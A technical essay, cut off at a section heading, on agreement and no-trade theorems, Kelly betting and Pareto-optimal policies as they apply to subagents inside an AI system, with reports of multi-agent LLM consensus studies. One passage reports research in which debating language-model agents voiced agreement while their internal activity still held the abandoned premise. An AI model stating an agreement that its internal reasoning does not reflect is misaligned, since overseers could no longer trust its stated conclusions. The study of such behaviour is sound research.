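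Information doesn't always reduce disagreement. The overall distance never rises, but news that divides the states into separate cells can leave the subagents in a cell where they disagree more. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* gives an example that adds a fifth state to the matching bits. Only A can recognise this state, and both subagents give it a probability of one half. The security pays 5 in the fifth state, 1 if the bits match and −1 if they differ. At first A's valuation can't be common knowledge, because it is 5 in the fifth state and −1/3 in all the others. Once A reports a value other than 5, B knows that the fifth state has not occurred. It is then common knowledge that A values the security at −1/3 and B values it at 1/3, and B buys it from A. The prior distance was at most 1/6 before the report, but it is 1/3 within the four remaining states.

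If subagents' priors differ only about rare events, where training puts little pressure on them to agree, the difference adds little to the betting expected on an average day, but it can dominate the betting when one of those events happens. Bach and Perea warn against treating improbable events as irrelevant, because in games that unfold over time, events that players thought wouldn't happen can determine what they do next.

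Bach and Perea consider beliefs about events to which an agent had given zero probability. They give each agent a list of priors in order of importance. The agent uses the first prior until it observes something to which that prior gave zero probability, then moves to the next prior that gives its observation positive probability. They prove that Aumann's theorem still holds for such agents if their lists are identical. If the lists differ at any level, the agents can have common knowledge of different posteriors under some arrangement of private information.

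### How common common priors are

*Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) includes work with Dov Samet on how often a common prior would exist if nothing in particular had produced one. Hellman and Samet held fixed what each subagent can observe and varied the posteriors. The answer depends on whether the subagents' information is what they call tight. When the subagents' meet is a single cell, the information is tight if splitting any cell of any subagent would break the meet into separate cells.

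Counting cells is enough to check this. With n subagents and S states, the information is tight exactly when the subagents have (n − 1)S + 1 cells in total, the most they can have without breaking up the meet. Two subagents and four states therefore need five cells. The subagents in the matching-bits example have only four. They have five when A also sees B's bit whenever its own is 1, which is why a common prior existed in that case.

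If the information is tight, every possible set of posteriors fits a common prior, because only one chain of cells connects any two states. One can choose a probability for the first state and use each subagent's posteriors in turn to work out the others, and no second chain can give a conflicting answer. If the information isn't tight, some pair of states is connected by at least two chains, and the posteriors fit a common prior only if all the chains give the same answer. In the original matching-bits example, the four states form a loop. With A at 1/3 and B at 2/3, each step round the loop doubles or halves the probability, and the steps don't cancel, so no common prior fits.

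Hellman and Samet prove that when the information isn't tight, the posteriors that fit a common prior are nowhere dense. Any set of posteriors can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that it fits no common prior, and small enough further changes won't produce one. Subagents that read separate files usually have information that isn't tight. If A might see any of 10 things and B any of 20, and every combination is possible, there are 200 states but only 30 cells, and tightness requires 201 cells. Such subagents would almost never have a common prior by coincidence, so one has to come from their training or instructions.

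Subagents whose posteriors almost fit a common prior can expect only small gains from a bet of a given size. Suppose subagents A and B each see an independent fair bit, and both correctly put the probability that the bits match at 50%. If a small error moves A to 51% whichever bit it sees, no common prior fits their posteriors any more, but the prior distance is only 0.01. In a bet with 10 units at stake on each side, they could not both expect to gain more than 0.1 units, so charging each of them 0.11 units to bet would stop them.

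## When common knowledge or Bayesian reasoning is imperfect

Two subagents with the same prior may still bet against each other, because the agreement and no-trade theorems also require their estimates, or their willingness to trade, to be common knowledge. Each subagent must also update by Bayes' rule and work out what the other's behaviour implies. Real subagents meet these conditions only approximately. Some errors cause disagreements no larger than the errors themselves, but others that look just as small remove the guarantee of agreement or no trade.

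### Nearly common knowledge

Common knowledge requires certainty at every level, so a channel that occasionally loses a message is enough to prevent it. Common p-belief is weaker. An event is common p-belief if every subagent gives it a probability of at least p, every subagent gives a probability of at least p to that fact, and so on.

As with common knowledge, we can check for common p-belief without going through the levels one at a time. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* calls an event p-self-evident if every subagent gives it a probability of at least p whenever it occurs. An event E is common p-belief if some p-self-evident event has occurred, and every subagent gives E a probability of at least p whenever that p-self-evident event occurs.

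Suppose there are 101 equally likely runs of a new method, 99 of them ordinary, and the method works in 49 of the ordinary ones. In one of the two unusual runs, the method works and only B recognizes that the run is unusual. In the other, the method fails and only A recognizes this. In an ordinary run, A cannot rule out the unusual run that only B would recognize, so A's probability that the method works is 50/100. B cannot rule out the one that only A would recognize, so B's probability is 49/100. Each is 99% sure that the run is ordinary, so it is common 0.99-belief that A's probability is 50% and B's is 49%.

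Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that if two agents share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Zvika Neeman later tightened the bound to 1 − p. For p = 0.99, the two bounds are 0.02 and 0.01. The 101 runs reach Neeman's bound, so it can't be lowered.

The proof adapts Aumann's. Let C be the event that the posteriors for some event E are common p-belief, and let x be the probability of E given C. Let D be the union of the cells in which A gives C a probability of at least p. A's posterior is the same number, a, in each of these cells, so a is also the probability of E given D. D contains C, and C accounts for at least a share p of D's probability. So a is at least px, even if E never happens in the rest of D, and at most px + (1 − p), even if E always happens there. The same limits apply to B's posterior, so the two posteriors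 differ by at most 1 − p. Comparing each posterior separately with x gives only the weaker bound.

The argument also limits how much subagents can expect to gain by betting with each other. If no subagent can win or lose more than M units, and it is common p-belief that A expects to gain at least g_A and B at least g_B, then g_A + g_B is at most 2M(1 − p). For M = 10 and p = 0.99, the sum is at most 0.2 units.

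Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use a different measure of closeness. Their condition concerns a group of states that each agent can recognise almost perfectly, with a mismatch of at most δ times the group's probability. The estimates must have their stated values in all but a fraction ε of the group. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the estimates differ by at most

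(2δ + ε) ÷ (1 + δ).

For the ordinary runs, δ is 1/99 and ε is 0, so the bound is 0.02, twice the actual gap. The theorem's advantage is that it also covers continuous quantities, where an estimate usually has zero chance of taking any particular exact value, because it can use ranges instead. If it is common knowledge that A's estimate is in one range and B's in another, the ranges must overlap.

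Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider subagents that exchange estimates over a noisy channel. If the error in each message has a variance of at most ε, the final estimates of a quantity X have an expected squared gap of at most 2√(ε × Var(X)). For a yes-or-no question with a prior of 50%, errors with a standard deviation of s therefore give a typical gap of at most √s, or 0.1 when s is 0.01. The proof does not assume a particular error distribution, so it also covers rounding. On such a question, subagents that report to the nearest hundredth typically end up within 0.07 of each other, though they may not have pooled what they know, as in the matching-bits example.

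### Confirmations without end

Many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" are not enough for common p-belief. In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that two players can reach any number of these levels and still act as if they had exchanged no messages.

In a version with subagents, A and B each keep an old method or switch to a new one. The old method is right in the usual state, and the new one is right in a rarer state. Only A learns which state holds.

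| State | Both keep | Both switch | Only one switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 each | 0 each | −20 for the one that switches, 0 for the other |
| Rare | 0 each | 10 each | −20 for the one that switches, 0 for the other |

In the rare state, A's computer automatically notifies B's, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is. On average, 99 messages arrive before that happens. Each subagent sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

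Suppose A keeps the old method in the usual state, where switching can never do better. If B has received nothing, the state is almost certainly the usual one, so B also keeps the old method. Suppose next that A has sent one message and received no reply. Either A's message got lost, with probability 0.01, or B's reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. A therefore thinks there is a 50.25% chance that B received nothing and will keep the old method. If A switches, it loses 20 units in that case and gains at most 10 otherwise, an average loss of at least 5 units. Keeping the old method gives A 0, so A keeps it in this case too.

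The same reasoning then applies to B when it has sent one reply and heard nothing more, to A when it has sent two messages, and so on. Neither subagent ever switches, no matter how many messages arrive or how small the chance of losing one.

This doesn't contradict the bounds on disagreement, because the rare state is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. However long the exchange, the subagent waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely that its own last message got lost than that the reply did. Once a message has arrived, the subagents agree about the state but can't coordinate their actions. Finite levels of knowledge don't limit disagreement, since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's agents can repeat conflicting estimates for any number of steps before they agree.

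The subagents would do better without the confirmations. If A sends a single message and B never replies, A is 99% sure that the message arrived, and B is certain once it has. Its arrival is then common 0.99-belief. A expects (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 20) = 9.7 units from switching, so both can switch. A designer who wants subagents to act together should probably give them one reliable announcement and not let them acknowledge each other's acknowledgements.

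### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Aumann's theorem is often summarised as saying that people with the same prior can't have common knowledge of different posteriors. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that the proof also needs four things to be common knowledge: which prior the agents share, that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman gives examples in which the agents do in fact share a prior and meet the other three conditions, but this isn't common knowledge, and they still openly disagree.

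One example has six states, and the event is that the state's number is even. A always has a uniform prior and learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state, so A's posterior is always 1/2. B learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If it is in {1, 2, 3}, B also has a uniform prior, and its posterior is 1/3. If it were in {4, 5, 6}, B would have had a different prior, with state 5 four times as likely as each of the others, and its posterior would be (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 4 + 1), which is also 1/3.

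In state 1, both subagents have the uniform prior and have updated it correctly, and it is common knowledge that A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. If B had the uniform prior in every state, its posterior would be 2/3 in the second group, so neither 1/3 nor 2/3 could be common knowledge as B's posterior.

Even common knowledge that the priors are the same doesn't guarantee agreement. In another of Lederman's examples, it is common knowledge that two agents always share a prior, but which prior they share depends on the state, and their posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2 are common knowledge. The agents can know what the prior is, know that they know it, and so on for any finite number of levels, and still disagree in this way. In a third example, the prior itself is common knowledge and both agents update correctly, but one of them would have updated wrongly in other states, and their posteriors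 of 1/3 and 1/2 are common knowledge.

Lederman's motivating case is similar to that of subagents trained together. Scientists with similar educations might have the same priors by the end of their training, yet they often disagree publicly about theories in their field. Lederman's examples show that such disagreement doesn't imply different priors, contrary to the usual argument. So an observer who sees subagents disagree openly can't conclude that their training failed to give them a common prior.

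The no-trade theorem still holds, because it applies only when one distribution fits the subagents' posteriors in every state. No such distribution exists for the six states, so A and B can bet against each other as if they had different priors. To prevent this, a designer needs subagents whose priors would also have matched in situations that never arose.

Subagents that can't inspect each other have little evidence about whether they share a prior. A sees B's estimate, but not how B would have responded to other files. Even if B is a copy of A, A can't be sure, since separate copies often answer differently. A designer could test for a common prior by collecting each subagent's estimates for a range of possible files, then give every subagent a document with all the answers. To make those answers common knowledge, the document would also have to say that every subagent has received it.

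### Errors in updating

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (John Geanakoplos, 1989) examines how imperfect agents' reasoning can be before speculation becomes possible despite a common prior. The errors it considers include failing to learn from not observing something. For example, a subagent that would have received an alert if a method worked should treat silence as evidence that it doesn't work, but may overlook this.

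Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the method works only in state 2. B has no private information, so it always assigns probability 1/3 to the method working. The table shows two ways A could misread its evidence.

| State | Method | Case 1: states A considers possible | A's estimate | Case 2: states A considers possible | A's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
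| 2 | works | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | fails | 2, 3 | 1/2 | 2, 3 | 1/2 |

In case 1, A makes a mistake only in state 3. There it has ruled out state 1, which it could not have done in state 2, so it should realise that the state is 3. Because of this mistake, A's probability is 1/2 in every state, and it is common knowledge that A's probability is 1/2 and B's is 1/3.

In case 2, A recognises state 2 when it occurs, but in states 1 and 3 it doesn't notice that it hasn't recognised state 2. A's estimate can now be 1/2 or 1, so it is not common knowledge, and the subagents don't openly disagree about an exact number. Lederman notes that Aumann's theorem still holds for agents like A, who know what they know and are never certain of a falsehood but may not notice what they don't know.

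Case 2 still permits betting. Suppose A stakes 4 units on success and B stakes 6 on failure. In both cases A expects to gain at least 1 unit in every state, and B expects to gain 2/3 of a unit. It is common knowledge that both want the bet, even though A loses 2/3 of a unit on average. An error can therefore break the no-trade theorem without breaking the agreement theorem.

It has been hard to say exactly which errors are harmless. Geanakoplos stated a version of the agreement theorem for agents who satisfy a condition called balancedness. Lederman showed in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* that this version is false, using a five-state example in which three of the states form case 1. A satisfies balancedness in that example only because of what it would consider possible in one of the other two states. Lederman's replacement condition, local balancedness, makes the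 theorem correct and extends it to agents who are sometimes certain of false things.

An agent with imprecise perception can have the same problem even if its logic is perfect. In an example from *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and can judge its height and width only to within 0.6 centimetres. An eight-sided die determined which of six rectangles she sees and whether a card gives her a hint. Walter knows the set-up but sees nothing. Five of the eight outcomes belong to a particular event, so Walter's probability for it is 5/8. Whatever Clarisse sees, half of the outcomes she can't rule out belong to the event, so her probability is always 1/2. A subagent that extracts facts from long files with limited precision could be in Clarisse's position.

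*Inertial Updating with General Information* describes a disagreement in which neither side makes an error by the usual standards. Bayes' rule applies when a subagent learns that an event has occurred, but a subagent might instead learn that one scenario is at least twice as likely as another, with no idea of how the message came about. An inertial updater chooses the probability distribution closest to its prior among those that fit the message. Many measures of distance give the same result as Bayes' rule when the message is that an event has occurred, and the same result as one another when the message is that an event's probability is in some range, such as 60% to 70%. They can give different results for other messages, so subagents that use different measures can disagree even if they share a prior and receive the same message.

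Suppose Alice and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three states. A scientific panel announces that the true probabilities are either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Alice and Bob each adopt whichever is closer to their prior, but they measure distance differently. Alice uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives distances of 0.0241 and 0.0238, so she adopts the second. Bob uses a measure based on square roots, which gives 0.0059 and 0.0061, so he adopts the first. Alice now assigns the second state a probability of 0.405, while Bob assigns it 0.375.

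This disagreement explains why, in the earlier example, two risk-averse traders who each hold 5 units in every state still want to bet about 0.3 units on the second state. With square-root utility, the bet is worth the same as a certain gain of only 0.006 units to Alice and 0.003 to Bob. Copies of one model would probably choose the same way if they interpret messages consistently, but separately trained subagents might need an explicit shared rule for messages like the panel's.

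### Limited computation

Li and Deng (2025) ask in *Will AI Trade?* whether limited computing power can cause trade between agents with the same beliefs. In their model, each agent commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves that must eventually repeat. The length of the repeating part represents the agent's computing power. The agents are in equilibrium if neither could gain by changing its sequence, or if any such gain vanishes as their computing power grows.

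Li and Deng studied two agents whose computing power grows without limit and is almost the same. They proved that the agents can reach equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal. If it is identical, some games have no equilibrium.

In Matching Pennies, A wins a round if the two coins match, and B wins if they differ. If both agents repeat their moves every four rounds, B can choose a sequence that differs from A's in every round. A would then want to change its own sequence, and the two never settle. If B instead repeats every five rounds, each of A's four moves meets each of B's five exactly once over 20 rounds, so the order of the moves doesn't matter. If A plays heads half the time, B wins half the rounds whatever it does. B can only split its five moves three to two, so A could win 60% of rounds by always playing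 B's more common side. This advantage shrinks as the sequences get longer. If the agents can also use less power than they have, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium, because either agent can copy the other's cycle length.

Li and Deng use "trade" to mean a failure to reach equilibrium. This differs from trade in the no-trade theorem because the agents exchange nothing, have no private information and never hold different beliefs. The result depends on each agent committing to a predictable sequence. A subagent that can draw random numbers avoids the problem, and language models usually choose their output partly at random. The result does identify a risk that copies with opposed aims can predict each other by running the same computation.

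The no-trade theorem requires a different computation, working out what the other side's acceptance implies and what that side infers in turn.

### People who bet despite a common prior

Experimenters can give people a common prior by explaining the rules to everyone and drawing the state at random. Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat tested the no-betting prediction this way in the early 2000s. The table shows a game of the kind they used, with four equally likely states. The payment takes place only if both players accept the bet.

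| State | Payment from B to A | A learns | B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −28 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | −16 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

If each player considers only its own information, A expects to gain 2 units from the bet whatever it learns, and B expects to gain 4 units when it learns "2 or 3". Fully rational players never bet, however, for much the same reason as in the five-signal example. B refuses in state 1, so A can only lose by betting when it learns "1 or 2", and it refuses too. B then refuses at "2 or 3" for the same reason, and so does A at "3 or 4".

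If both players consider only their own information, A accepts every time and B accepts in states 2, 3 and 4. A then loses 6 units per round on average, although it expects to gain 2. Sonsino, Erev and Gilat found that people often accepted bets that no-trade reasoning rules out, and that practice reduced the betting only slowly.

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, modelled errors of this kind. In their models, people choose better options more often than worse ones and may underestimate how carefully others choose. Their experiments supported the idea of imperfect choice, and in some games people also underestimated how carefully others chose.

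In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2009) studied a related situation in which two players each privately learn their own strength and choose whether to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both compromise, each gets something in between. The strongest players have no reason to compromise, so anyone willing to do so is probably not among the strongest, and the next strongest should therefore fight too. The same reasoning applies to each weaker player in turn, so everyone should fight. In the experiment, people often compromised, and did so more when compromise paid better.

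In these games, as with the naive reasoners in the five-signal example, failing to reason about the other side is enough to explain the betting. A designer could look for this failure by checking whether a subagent's bets turn out worse when the other side accepts freely, a pattern a careful reasoner would have allowed for.

### Whether copies of one model reach agreement

In the simplest tests, copies of a language model try to agree on a number. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave 15 copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, random starting values and asked them to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. The copies had no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every copy saw all the proposals from the previous round. With no saboteur among the copies, all 15 finished on the same number in six to nine of the ten trials run under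 each setting.

All ten trials succeeded once Anand and Pappas removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before showing the rest to the copies. Each copy was trying to move towards where most of the others were, and this was much easier to see without the extreme proposals.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) ran hundreds of simulations of a similar game and also found agreement unreliable, even without saboteurs. Larger groups did worse. Groups usually failed by running out of time or ceasing to converge, and rarely by settling on a corrupted value. Anand and Pappas report that this earlier study used Qwen3-8B, another small model, so stronger models may well do better in both experiments.

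Neither game tests Aumann's theorem, because there is no fact to be right about and no private evidence. They are closer to the electronic mail game, in which the players want to act together and have to predict each other. The maze experiments by Shi and colleagues are closer to the theorem's setting. Two agents each saw a map of a six-by-six maze with half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. Shi and colleagues tested four GPT models on 30 mazes, with ten runs of each.

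Correcting the models' stated probabilities at least doubled the success rate after four rounds for every model. Letting the agents exchange their full written responses worked worst, with success close to zero for both models tested this way, although one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

Part of the improvement came from correcting the models' habit of favouring up or left too often, although the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, simply replacing any answer that favoured up or left with equal chances of down and right did about as well as the full correction.

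Agents can also state an agreement that their internal activity doesn't reflect. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave up their answer when all the other agents in a debate contradicted it. The researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words to look for the premise behind the abandoned answer. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented that premise. The premise still appeared in all four models when the researchers hid or removed the agents' earlier answers, so the agents were not just rereading what they had written.

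A represented premise is not necessarily a belief, and adding its representation back into the network restored the original answer only in the Qwen models. But if agents give in because the others are unanimous, rather than because they have worked out what the others' answers imply, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A market or vote that counted each stated answer as a separate judgment would then overstate the support for that answer.

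## How bets between subagents reproduce Bayesian learning

Bets between subagents with different priors can help the whole system learn whose predictions to rely on, even if no subagent ever changes its mind. Suppose the subagents bet with weight, which is each one's share of influence over the joint decision. Subagents whose predictions come true gain weight, and the others lose it. If each stakes the right amount, the weights change exactly as Bayes' rule would change an observer's confidence in each subagent.

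### How much to stake

The right amount comes from Kelly betting, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a subagent with wealth w gives an event a probability of p. A share that pays 1 unit if the event happens costs m, and a share that pays 1 unit if it doesn't happen costs 1 − m. If p is greater than m, the subagent would maximise its expected wealth by spending everything on the event. But a single failure would then ruin it, and over many such bets it would almost certainly go bankrupt. A Kelly bettor instead maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the fraction of its wealth that it stakes as

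(p − m) ÷ (1 − m).

At a price of 0.5, a Kelly bettor who is 60% sure of an outcome stakes 20% of its wealth on it. Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor will, with probability 1, end up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who follows a different rule.

The same bet has a simpler description. The bettor spends a fraction p of its wealth on the event and the remaining 1 − p against it, whatever the price. Two opposite shares together cost 1 unit and always pay 1 unit, so holding both is the same as holding cash, and only the surplus on one side is really a bet. To check that p is the best fraction, call the fraction a. The bettor's wealth becomes w × a/m if the event happens and w × (1 − a)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The part of the expected logarithm that depends on a is

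p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a),

which is largest when a = p.

A Kelly bettor's wealth is therefore multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. In both cases, the factor is the probability the bettor gave the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price. Every bettor faces the same price, so the ratio of two bettors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses in the same way. The subagents with logarithmic utility who began with 50 units each and priors of 60% and 40% were Kelly betting when they arranged to end up with 60 and 40.

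### Two bettors and a coin

Scott Garrabrant illustrates this with a coin. In a version with subagents, A and B each have 100 dollars. A gives heads a 60% chance, B gives it 10%, and an outsider offers even odds on either side. A bets 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, while B bets 10 on heads and 90 on tails. The coin lands heads and the winning bets double, leaving A with 120 dollars and B with 20. That 6 to 1 ratio matches the ratio of the probabilities they gave heads.

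Suppose a third bettor, C, has 200 dollars and no opinion about coins, but thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. C therefore gives heads a 35% chance on the first flip. After the coin lands heads, C thinks A is six times as likely as B to be right, and gives heads a 37/70 chance, or about 53%, on the next flip.

| | A | B | A and B combined | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money before the first flip | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
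| Net bet on the first flip | 20 on heads | 80 on tails | 60 on tails | 60 on tails |
| Money after heads | 120 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Net bet on the second flip | 24 on heads | 16 on tails | 8 on heads | 8 on heads |

C's bets match the pair's because A and B together spend 60 + 10 = 70 dollars on heads, which is 35% of their 200 dollars. Two Kelly bettors together always bet like one agent whose probability is the average of theirs, weighted by wealth. The bets continue to match because the wealth of A and B changes in proportion to C's confidence in each.

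Other betting rules lack this property. If everyone put all their money on the outcome they thought more likely, A's 100 dollars on heads would cancel B's 100 on tails, while C would put 200 on tails. The total bet would depend on whether we counted A and B as one agent or two. Garrabrant considers it an advantage of Kelly betting that it doesn't matter where we draw the boundaries between agents. This is especially convenient for a neural network, where it is often unclear what counts as a subagent.

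The outsider isn't necessary for learning. If A and B bet only with each other, the price of heads must be 0.35 for their bets to balance. After heads, A has 100 × 0.6/0.35 = 171.43 dollars and B has 28.57, again a ratio of 6 to 1. The original bets are therefore equivalent to an internal bet, which gives A 6/7 of the money, and a joint bet with the outsider, which reduces the total from 200 to 140. For subagents that stake weight, only the internal bet matters, because the weights always add up to 1.

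The size of the stakes matters. If A and B each staked half as much as Kelly's formula recommends, A would have $135.71 after heads and B would have $64.29, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The pair would therefore have learned less from the flip than C did.

### A market of Kelly bettors

Beyond two bettors, Beygelzimer and colleagues analyse a market in which any number of Kelly bettors trade with each other at a price that balances their bets. If the bettors' shares of the total wealth are wᵢ and their probabilities are pᵢ, the price is

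m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

If the event happens, each bettor's share is multiplied by pᵢ/m, so the shares become wᵢpᵢ/m. These add up to 1 only if the price m equals the sum of the wᵢpᵢ. A Bayesian who thought bettor i was right with probability wᵢ would give the event this same probability.

They also prove a guarantee that holds even if no bettor is right. After a series of questions, bettor i's share of the wealth is its starting share, wᵢ, times the probability it gave to the whole series of answers, divided by the probability the market gave to that series. No share can be more than 1, so the market must have given the series at least wᵢ times the probability that bettor i gave it. With ten subagents that start with equal wealth, the market's probability for the series is at least a tenth of the best subagent's. The market's total logarithmic loss, which is the sum of ln(1/probability)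 over all the answers, therefore exceeds the best subagent's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. This limit holds for any number of questions, even if an adversary chooses the answers.

A simulation shows how a group of bettors can learn even when its members don't. One hundred bettors began with equal wealth and random beliefs about how often an event happens, and they never changed those beliefs. The event happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency, only because money moved from inaccurate bettors to accurate ones. In a run where the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who believed it happens about two thirds of the time. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior and seen the same 15 rounds.

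When every bettor staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and fitted a discounted frequency of past outcomes, in which each outcome counted 4% less than the one after it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a probability of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the bettor's own probability and m is the market's. Subagents that stake less than the Kelly amount might therefore be useful where conditions change, since the system would rely less on old results, but the weights would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

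The bettors in this model ignore what the price reveals about what the others know. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that if the bettors did consider this, the no-trade theorem implies that they should set λ to 0. Subagents will therefore produce this kind of learning only if their priors differ or if, like most of the trading programs in logical induction, they fail to learn from each other's bets.

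### One policy for subagents with different aims

The bettors so far have wanted only money. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the same rule for parties that have different aims as well as different beliefs and rely on one machine to act for all of them, such as a couple's domestic robot or an AI system shared by two countries. Abram Demski has pointed out that the result also applies to agents settling on a policy for themselves, so it can describe the subagents of one system.

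Each party has its own utility function and its own probabilities for what the machine will observe and what its actions will do. Before the machine starts, the parties choose a policy that specifies what the machine should do after any history of observations and actions. As in the no-trade theorem, whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on the utility each party expects from it under its own beliefs. The parties have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's beliefs.

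By Harsanyi's theorem, a Pareto-optimal machine maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights if the parties share the same beliefs. Critch uses a cake example to show why this fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob each value the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the machine and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob thinks the reverse. If the machine always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

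No fixed weights can produce this outcome. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to him scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the machine gives Bob everything when r is below 1/3, splits the cake when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything when r is above 2/3. At r = 1/3 and r = 2/3 two options tie, but however the machine breaks the tie, either Alice or Bob can't expect more than 20.

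Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy has starting weights w_A and w_B such that, after any history h, the machine chooses the action with the highest value of

w_A × P_A(h) × E_A[U_A | h, action] + w_B × P_B(h) × E_B[U_B | h, action].

P_A(h) is the probability that A gave in advance to the observations in h, given the actions the machine took. E_A[U_A | h, action] is the utility that A would expect if the machine took this action now and then kept to the policy. Conversely, if both starting weights are positive, any policy that follows this rule is Pareto-optimal. The machine uses each subagent's own beliefs to judge what is good for that subagent. It also shifts weight towards whichever subagent better predicted what it has seen, by the same ratio as a Kelly bet.

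In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. After red, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it, so she gets all of it.

In the proof, the machine can choose at random between any two policies before it starts, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve form a convex shape. A straight line touches the edge of this shape at any Pareto-optimal point, and the slope of the line gives weights for which the policy at that point maximises w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B].

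Next, Critch interprets the weighted sum as the expected utility of a single imaginary agent. A coin that the agent never sees lands on A with probability w_A and on B with probability w_B. If it lands on A, the world works as A believes and the agent has A's utility function, and likewise for B.

Finally, the best policy for a single agent must also be the best one from each point onwards, given what the agent has seen. The observations are evidence about the coin, so by Bayes' rule the agent's probability that the coin landed on A is proportional to w_A × P_A(h), which gives the recursion. Critch and Russell (2017) set out this last step in detail in *Servant of Many Masters* and note that essentially the same proof works for more than two parties.

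The imaginary coin links how the world works to whose aims matter, although no party believes in this link. Critch speculates that a person whose mind worked this way might feel she was discovering the answer to a moral question, when she was really shifting weight between several outlooks according to how well each one predicted.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch acknowledges that a machine that serves A and ignores B satisfies the recursion with w_B = 0. The weights change only when A and B disagree about what the machine will observe. If they disagree about a method's long-term effects and the machine will never observe those effects, that disagreement doesn't change the weights.

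### A test on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a simulated grid world, where an agent crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the agent has a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square on each move.

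In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of party 1 by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight in a row increased them about sixfold. At the ninth frame, the agent turned and went to goal 1. In a world with slips, the first move went wrong. Party 1 had given this zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later success could restore that weight, just as a Kelly bettor who bets nothing on the outcome that occurs loses everything and cannot win it back.

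Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's view of its prospects. From each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in the world as that party imagined it. In the world without slips, party 2 expected a good result until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. In the world with slips, party 1 could tell after the first move that the agent would never reach its goal. Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell note that such an agreement needs parties who will uphold it even after they lose. A system that lets subagents bet their weight must therefore be able to prevent losers from taking their weight back.

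The experiment shows that the method works as the theorem predicts on a very small problem. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, asked for tests in more environments. Another doubted that parties could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought people would often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favoured someone else. Fairness may matter less among subagents, but stating beliefs precisely is still a problem, since copies of one model often give inconsistent probabilities.

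### Whose interest the bets serve

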